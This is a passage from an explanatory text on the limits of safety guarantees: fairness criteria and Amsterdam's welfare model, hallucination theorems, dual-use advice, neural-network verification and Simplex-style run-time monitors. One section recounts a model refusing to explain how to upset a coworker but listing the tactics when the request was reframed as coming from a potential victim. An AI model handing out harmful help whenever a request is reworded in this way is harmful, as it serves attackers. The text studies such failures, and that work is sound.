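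In their model, the benefit of complying is the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much complying raises the chance of one. Suppose a favourable decision is worth 2.5 units and complying raises the chance by 40 percentage points in both groups, so people comply if their cost of doing so is below 1. Costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so 84% of the first group and 50% of the second comply. If the institution doubles the value of a favourable decision for the second group, 84% of that group complies too. The base rates are then equal, so equal error rates and equal precision no longer conflict.

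The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. Penn and Patty prove that suitable stakes always exist, but they must be unequal if one group faces higher costs across the board. Otherwise, equal stakes can always work, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance. The model suits tax compliance or honest applications for benefits, where people can respond to the rules in advance, but not a medical diagnosis or a past conviction, which no incentive can change. Even where the model fits, many people would consider higher fines or rewards for one ethnic group a worse violation of fairness than the one being removed.

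### Whether fairness requires these criteria

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness requires almost none of the standard criteria. Failing to meet a criterion that fairness does not require is no loss. He imagines people divided between two rooms, each carrying a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor that bases its predictions only on the coins.

Suppose each person in two rooms holds a coin. In the first room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while in the second room the chances are 60% and 40%. An algorithm predicts heads for any coin with a chance of heads above 50%. It wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Its precision is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second. Yet each prediction depends only on the person's own coin, not on the room, so it is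 hard to say who is treated unfairly. Using each coin's chance of heads as the score satisfies calibration within groups, and Hedden does not reject that criterion.

The argument is convincing for coins whose chances are known, but weaker for courts, which have to rely on records. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what a person does. A gap in error rates gives an auditor a reason to find out where the gap comes from, but it does not prove that a tool is unfair. Calibration is not enough by itself to make a tool fair, either. The score above that gave each person their group's base rate was perfectly calibrated within groups, although it used no information about people except their group.

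Dai and Xiao defend keeping all the conflicting criteria because each expresses what some people mean by fairness. That is a good argument for measuring all of them, but it doesn't help an institution decide what to do when improving one makes another worse. The city of Amsterdam had to make that decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped for fewer investigations and a higher share that found errors. Staff reviewed each flagged application before making a decision, so a flag alone did not lead to rejection.

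Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the care the city took with its model. The model used 15 pieces of data, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided data such as postcodes that might stand in for them. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

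As its criterion of fairness, the city chose to equalise the share of *all* applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calls this the false positive share, and gives figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
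| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Because these rates differ, the model could not have performed equally well for both groups on every measure unless its predictions were perfect.

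The city's criterion also does not guarantee equal false-positive rates. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 28% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

The city tested the first model on recent applications in 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It then tried to remove the bias against migrants by *reweighting* the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. In tests, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, and the city began a pilot with real applications in 2023. The table shows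 whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly. The city had also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which few institutions do.

| Process | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

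The first model also wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighting increased the difference. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background might leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Before the results, the city had written in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated most groups more equally than caseworkers did and was better at finding cases that needed investigation. In the pilot, the model flagged more applicants than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate.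 His team wanted another year to work on it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. In 2022 a council representing welfare recipients had told the city that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. No criterion in this section addresses that objection, because a tool can distribute wrongful investigations equally and still cause too many of them.

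### What the theorems explain in Amsterdam

The conflict between criteria explains why the original model looked biased against different groups on different measures. It also helps explain why reweighting narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in how reliable a flag was for each group.

The theorems rule out eliminating every fairness gap at once, but they allow several gaps to be narrowed together. Elzayn and Goldin's identity suggests that a more accurate model can often do this. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will *always* increase it by another.

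The theorems do not explain why the pilot failed. Amsterdam had chosen one criterion, and a model can always meet a single criterion, for example by flagging nobody. The reweighted model nearly met Amsterdam's criterion in tests but missed it in the pilot, so something must have differed between the two.

Distribution shift probably explains why the model flagged too many applications. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of a typical applicant. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the model's threshold for flagging an application. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

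Chance may also have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a relative difference of at least 22% between them, in either direction, would arise about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The labels in the data were another weakness. The city admitted that deciding whether a case had needed investigation was partly subjective. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same, and the tests would have counted some of its wrongful flags as correct. Every rate in the tables above depends on these judgements, so a model can appear to meet a fairness criterion because the labels are wrong.

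Groups can also differ in how predictable they are, which limits fairness even when no criteria conflict. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if even the best possible model makes errors on 20% of one group, any model with equal error rates across groups makes errors on at least 20% of every group, including one where 5% was achievable. Than also argues that small samples make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect model exists. But the theorem offered for this shows only that the ratio between the groups' error rates can be forced to at least a quarter, which doesn't rule out a ratio of one, or perfect equality. A model does still usually have fewer examples of a small group to learn from.

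Corrections like Amsterdam's have a mixed record elsewhere. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a different kind of correction, which adjusts a finished model's cut-offs for each group, on data from areas including criminal justice, lending and health care. It reduced the gap in selection rates between groups in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been large, but increased it in 3 of 4 where it had been small. In the other five large-gap cases, the correction also reduced the gap when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs on data not used to train the model. The number of cases is small, but the results suggest that a correction can fail because of how developers fit or measure it, even when the fairness criterion is achievable.

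## Limits on truthful and harmless answers from language models

Users want a language model's answers to be true, and developers also want them to be harmless. The most visible false answers are *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. Researchers and journalists often say hallucination is inevitable, a claim that combines three theorems with different premises. A system can avoid the falsehoods covered by all three theorems by declining to answer.

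### A truth function built to contradict the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a program that always finishes and returns one string for each input. It compares the model with a computable truth function that gives the only correct answer to every input. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, however long it is trained, it disagrees with this function on at least one input.

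The proof uses the same diagonal argument as the halting problem. It numbers the models in any collection that a program can list, such as all those that run in polynomial time, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. It then defines a truth function whose answer to question k differs from the answers of the first k models. Model k is wrong on question k and on every later one, so every model makes infinitely many errors.

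This truth function is constructed only to contradict the models, and it may have nothing to do with the facts people ask about. For any single computable truth function, the program that computes it makes no errors. The theorem therefore shows that no one training method can learn every computable function, which is a much weaker result than its usual summary suggests.

A language model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Whatever questions people tend to ask, a large enough table of stored answers will cover all but one in a million of them. This fits the title of a 2025 reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

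### Facts that appear only once

The second theorem predicts how often a model will state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of documents. The analysis assumes ideal conditions, in which the documents are independent, contain no errors, and each state at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, like what a stranger had for lunch, so the model cannot work out facts it has not seen. The model generates text without being asked a question.

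The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that each group of statements the model is about equally likely to write makes up the same share of its output as of real documents. This kind of calibration concerns how common statements are, not whether they are true. Pretraining pushes models towards it by rewarding them for matching the frequencies in the data.

Suppose a million posts each report one lunch, and 500,000 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. If the posts are put in random order, the last one has a probability of one half of reporting a lunch that none of the others mention. A new post therefore has about an even chance of reporting a lunch that is not in the model's training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.

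If the model wrote only about lunches it had seen, they would make up all of its output but only half of new posts, so it would not be calibrated. About half of its output must therefore describe lunches it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these took place, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that half is false. In the exact theorem, with a probability of at least 99%, the share of falsehoods is at least

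share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. With a million false lunches for every real one and perfect calibration, this is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

The bound also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a second assumption of this kind, the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

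The theorem sets no such limit for facts that appear repeatedly. Authors and publishers list their books and articles in many places, for example. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a network's limited capacity. Looking references up in a database would avoid the problem. The theorem also does not explain errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

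### Judging a statement and writing one

The third theorem connects writing falsehoods with failing to recognise them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn any model into a judge of statements. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the judge accepts a statement when the model's probability of writing it is above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The judge's test consists half of valid statements, drawn as in the training data, and half of falsehoods picked at random. If the judge errs on a share J of this test and there are V valid statements, the share of the model's output that is false is at least

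2J − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the data. If the judge errs on 10% of the test, there are 100 falsehoods for every valid statement, and δ is zero, at least 19% of the output is false.

The factor of two comes from the falsehoods that the judge accepts, each of which makes up 1/(2E) of the test but more than 1/E of the model's output. The judge's other mistakes are valid statements that it rejects because the model rarely writes them. When δ is zero, statements below the threshold are as common in the model's output as in the data. The valid statements below the threshold make up at most V/E of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most 1/E, and the other statements below the threshold are false.

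The judge is a mathematical device, so J is not the model's score on a true-or-false test, and a developer cannot calculate the bound from that score.

This theorem applies to more than rare facts. Language models of the 1980s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model makes the same prediction after "completely out of" whether the phrase follows "she lost it" or "he lost it". If both are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time.

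For arbitrary facts, the approach also improves on Kalai and Vempala's bound. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes the third term of their bound 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a version that replaces this term with 2/364 and allows for questions and for "I don't know" in the training data. If 20 million of 100 million training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model must answer falsely at least 18% of the time on questions drawn like the training examples. A known method answers falsely about 20% of the time. Adding more honest "I don't know" answers to the data does not by itself remove the limit.

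### Declining to answer

Santosh Vempala, who worked on both of these theorems, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) that hallucinations are inevitable because language models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, about the same research, rejects the claim that they are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a model that imitates its data and the second is about a system that people can build from such a model.

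Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". Their bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated. For instance, if 10% of the training answers are "I don't know", a model that always gives this answer has a δ of 0.9, so the bound falls below zero. Later stages of training already make models less well calibrated, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining.

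Xu's theorem still applies to the database system, because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer when the truth function allows only one correct answer, even though that reply does not mislead the user.

The system's weakness is that it answers few questions, like a sound verifier that nearly always returns "unknown". A useful model has to answer many questions that no database covers, and to do so safely it must estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

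### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models measure the share of answers that are right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses gets the best score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a helpful answer with factual errors.

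Penalizing wrong answers changes when guessing is worthwhile. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is then worthwhile only if p is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

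The ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, depends on the scoring rule. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions compared with −56.2 for o4-mini. Both would have scored higher by never answering, which earns zero.

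Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. In February 2026 they tried open rubrics on four leading models, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, in one case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

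This experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a known safeguard, but not how much less models would hallucinate if developers trained them for such scores. Incentives cannot be the whole problem, because without the safeguard all four models were too confident in their answers and scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

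### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models cannot search the web and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, the best score was 4.8 and only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a best score of 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

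The table breaks down some results, using the published accuracy, net scores and error rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

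Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than the most accurate models of 2025, mainly because it knows more. When it does not know the full answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Other current models are much more cautious, and Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time (last column). This rate measures caution rather than knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest at 8%. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these figures measures how often a model misleads people in everyday use.

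### Advice that an attacker can read

A true answer can do harm if someone misuses it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe two requests they sent to Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to tell them how to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed likely tactics, such as correcting a person in public, when they posed as someone who feared such treatment. A user who intends harm can get these tactics by sending the second request.

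Refusing both would leave honest users without answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones Fable 5 refused, but 56% when refusals counted as failures.

Mattsson and colleagues study whether clever advice could help only the honest user. In their model, a defender and an attacker each choose an action at the same time, and one's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs, but the game may be too large for them to solve. The AI can solve it, but does not know who is asking. They prove that the following cannot all hold:

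- in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his;
- the advice is public, so both players can read and understand it.

For example, suppose a guard can protect either a vault worth 2 or a shop worth 1, and a thief robs one of them. The guard's best strategy is to protect the vault two-thirds of the time, which limits her average loss to 2/3 whichever target the thief chooses. The thief's best strategy makes the guard's average loss the same whichever place she protects. If he robs the vault with probability q, she loses 1 − q on average by guarding the vault and 2q by guarding the shop, so q must be 1/3.

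In a game with thousands of actions, the hard part is finding which ones the best strategies use, and the attacker can work this out from the defender's strategy. Her actions are the ones she sometimes plays, and his are the ones that do best against her strategy. He then only has to solve a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that he can do this and can compute anything the defender can. It also excludes games with certain exact ties, which are rare.

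Any two of the conditions can hold together, because the AI can advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing. Saying nothing protects the defender only if the attacker cannot solve the game alone, which depends on an unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than linear equations.

The theorem proves less harm than its wording suggests. A guard who follows the advice loses no more than 2/3 on average, whatever the thief learns. In larger games, she misses the chance to profit from his mistakes, and a defender who ignores the advice may face a better-prepared attacker. The theorem also doesn't establish how much help the AI would have to give up to keep the attacker ignorant. Since the first condition requires full help in every game, slightly imperfect advice might do much to keep him ignorant.

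### Choosing whom to tell and what to say

A second model in the same paper quantifies the benefit of selective advice. A treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one, and they split it if both find it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, she always finds it and has to share it half the time, so her average rises to three-quarters. If the AI tells both players, each again gets half.

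An AI can give advice privately only if it knows who is asking. Developers already limit early access to some of their strongest models to organisations they have vetted, and an AI could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. But attackers can lie, so these checks work only to the extent that the AI can verify the answers or make the pretence hard to keep up. Filters on requests and answers have the same problem, because the same text can serve a victim or an attacker.

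Public advice can also help the defender if the AI chooses what to reveal. Suppose four situations are equally likely. Only the defender's choice matters in the first two, and only the attacker's matters in the other two. Without information, each player wins half the time. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender wins in the first two and the attacker wins in the others, so each still wins half the time. If the AI reveals the situation only when it is one of the first two, the defender always wins in those and wins half the time in the others, for a total of three-quarters. Finding the best facts to reveal can be computationally hard, even in simple security games.

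Even competent help can leave a player worse off when one player's gain is not always the other's loss. In one of the paper's games, the defender can bet on which of two situations holds. Without advice, she declines the risky bet and gets 3. With private advice, she bets correctly every time, but the attacker expects this and changes his action, so she gets only 2.

Silence can also reveal information. In another game, the AI can deter an attacker by showing him that a defender is strong. If the AI stays silent, he infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. The defender, who is equally likely to be strong or weak, gets −3.5 on average instead of the 2 she would get without the AI. She would avoid both losses if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent and the attacker believed it.

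## Restricting what a system may do and where

No procedure can verify every program, and no known method can quickly verify every neural network, but developers rarely need either. They can prove exact properties of one small component, let a complex system act only while a simple trusted one could still take over and keep it safe, or specify in advance the conditions under which a system may run. These restrictions often make a proof possible, but the proof then covers less of what the system does.

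### Collision warnings for drones

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is a newer design, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises which way to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Guy Katz's group then tested its verifier on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

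The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them select the network: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose their separation in height, which has nine. The selected network receives the other five:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft in feet;
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft in radians, where 0 is straight ahead;
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to the drone's, in radians;
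- v and w, the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft in feet per second.

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. It computes a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

One property that Katz's group checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. In symbols, if

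1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,

then the score for "clear of conflict" is higher than the lowest of the other four scores. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours. The group left out the other three, which apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for about a minute or more. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the proof covers infinitely many.

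The formula covers fewer cases than the sentence it translates. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 includes aircraft that approach up to 2.4 degrees to one side of head-on but excludes those equally close to head-on from the other side, whose headings are near −3.14. The formula also covers only extreme situations, in which the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and, if they are at the same height, are less than a second from colliding. A strong turn would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The property therefore shows that the networks are consistent in an obvious case, but not that their advice prevents collisions.

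Katz's group tried to verify nine other properties, with mixed results. Reluplex ran out of time trying to prove that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height. It found that another network gave advice that contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the developers later reconsidered the specification and judged the failures acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

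ACAS Xu suits verification because each network has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, and the table defines the right answers. But a proof about a network concerns one piece of advice for one set of measurements. It does not show that the sensors are accurate, that the drone turns as advised, or that a series of turns takes the two aircraft safely past each other. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of F-16s controlled directly by collision-avoidance networks, and two of the aircraft collided.

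### Verified software

Small ordinary programs with an exact specification are easier to verify than neural networks. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use memory and devices. Its designers kept it small by moving functions such as file storage into separate programs. Even so, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

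Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make such proofs cheap enough for much more software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, and said the project took a few weeks.

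The proofs build on *fuzz tests*, small programs that run a library on large numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into specifications. Each specification requires the test program to exit normally on every allowed input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a small proof checker confirmed them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions, which make clear how much lies outside the guarantee.

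| Condition | What the proofs leave open |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger files |
| A single thread | Programs that run several sequences of steps at once |
| Code compiled for RISC-V chips | The same library on most laptops and servers |
| A model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Behaviour where the real system differs from the model |
| 239 chosen entry points | Other ways of calling the libraries |
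| No crash, memory error or failed check | Wrong results |

The limit to one thread makes the proof much easier, because two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders and a proof has to cover all of them. The choice of chip also affects the difficulty. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86, the design in most PCs, is much more widely used than RISC-V and much harder to model. His team's proof, published a week after Anthropic's, covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, but only that one program.

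The few weeks spent on proofs for 123 libraries and the 20 person-years spent on seL4 are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas a library for reading images could return the wrong picture every time and still meet Anthropic's specification. In some cases Claude also had to fix bugs before a proof was possible, so those guarantees apply to the patched versions. Still, memory errors are among the flaws that attackers exploit most, and ruling them out for every input under 64 megabytes is very useful even if the output may be wrong.

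### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce *run-time assurance*, in which a simple system watches a complex one and overrides it when necessary. The complex system can be a person, as in this case, or a neural network.

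The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has an unverified complex controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747.

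The monitor must act before a rule is broken. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Engineers distinguish the states that obey the rule from the *safe set*, the states from which the fallback can keep the system within the rule forever. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second the safe set contains only positions at least 40 metres from the wall.

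If the monitor checks the car every half second, each round works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as holding the speed at 20.
2. The monitor predicts where this command would leave the car half a second later, which is 10 metres closer to the wall.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the car follows the command. Here that requires a distance of at least 50 metres now, so that 40 remain.
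4. Otherwise, the fallback brakes.

At 52 metres, the monitor would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After accelerating for half a second, the car would be travelling at 21 metres per second, so it would need about 54 metres in total to stop, 10 for the half second and 44 for braking.

The proof of safety is short. The car starts in the safe set. In each round, it either follows a command that the monitor has checked will keep it in the set, or it brakes, which keeps it there by definition. So the car never leaves the set and never hits the wall. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could be a huge network or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification doesn't get harder as that controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after an update. Strictly speaking, test miles have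 to be counted from zero again after each update.

Mehmood and colleagues showed that even the fallback need not be verified. In their version, the monitor stores a complete plan that it has already checked, such as "steer to the side of the road and stop". An unverified planner keeps producing new plans that begin with the complex controller's next command. The monitor adopts a new plan only if it can show that following the plan would be safe forever. If the check fails or takes too long, the car continues with the stored plan. Every plan in use has therefore passed a check, and safety follows by the same step-by-step argument. In the F-16 simulation, 15 aircraft crossed a circle this way without coming within 1,500 feet of one another. This approach requires much more computing while the system is running.

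A monitor that rejects every new plan is also safe, as Mehmood's group notes, but it makes the complex controller useless. How often the fallback takes over depends on how precisely engineers know the safe set. If they could prove only that the brakes achieve 4 metres per second squared, the monitor would have to intervene at 60 metres instead of 50. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this knowledge is the main constraint on a switching rule. Engineers can calculate a fallback and a switching rule directly for systems whose equations are linear, but no general method exists for most other systems.

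### Bad sensors and missing fallbacks

The monitor relies entirely on sensors, so it can fail even when its logic is correct. Suppose the car's sensor reads 60 metres when the wall is really 45 metres away. The monitor approves the current speed twice, because according to the sensor the car will still have 50 and then 40 metres left. After one second it triggers the brakes, but the wall is then only 25 metres away, and the car hits it at about 12 metres per second.

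If engineers know that the sensor's error never exceeds 15 metres, they can subtract 15 metres from each reading and brake earlier. No margin helps if the sensor misses the wall, which is the more likely problem when a neural network has to recognise obstacles. A second copy of the same network would probably miss the same wall. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the architecture to perception and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. But proving safety then requires showing that the simpler detector finds every obstacle that matters, and that requirement is much harder to state than a stopping distance.

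The model can be wrong too. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, so the rule that triggers at 50 metres acts too late. A cautious model can allow for the worst road the designers expect, but not for one they didn't think of. The monitor and the fallback must also run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it can fail if the computer shared by the controller, monitor and fallback crashes.

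Some systems have no safe fallback. A drone can usually land, but stopping a car in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be worse than driving on. Mehmood's group suggests that fast aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene, though this is safe only until the fuel runs out. A surgical robot in the middle of an operation can neither stop nor continue without risk. In such cases, the safe set that the proof starts from may be tiny or empty.

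Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence, not a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. Even so, it is the most practical way to get a guarantee for a system with a large learned component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. Run-time assurance instead aims to limit what the learned controller may do.

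### Declared operating conditions

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a driverless car, it might be mapped streets in one city, speeds up to 50 miles per hour, and no snow. If the tests include little heavy rain, as in the chapter on testing, the company can exclude heavy rain from the domain so that the tests match the conditions in which the cars actually drive.

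Some regulators restrict automated cars to a defined operating domain. California requires companies that deploy driverless cars to declare a domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. European Union rules of 2022 for fully automated vehicles require a car that reaches the edge of its domain to bring itself to a safe stop. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane while the driver does something else, sets part of the domain itself by allowing the system to operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the system asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must begin to stop the car, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

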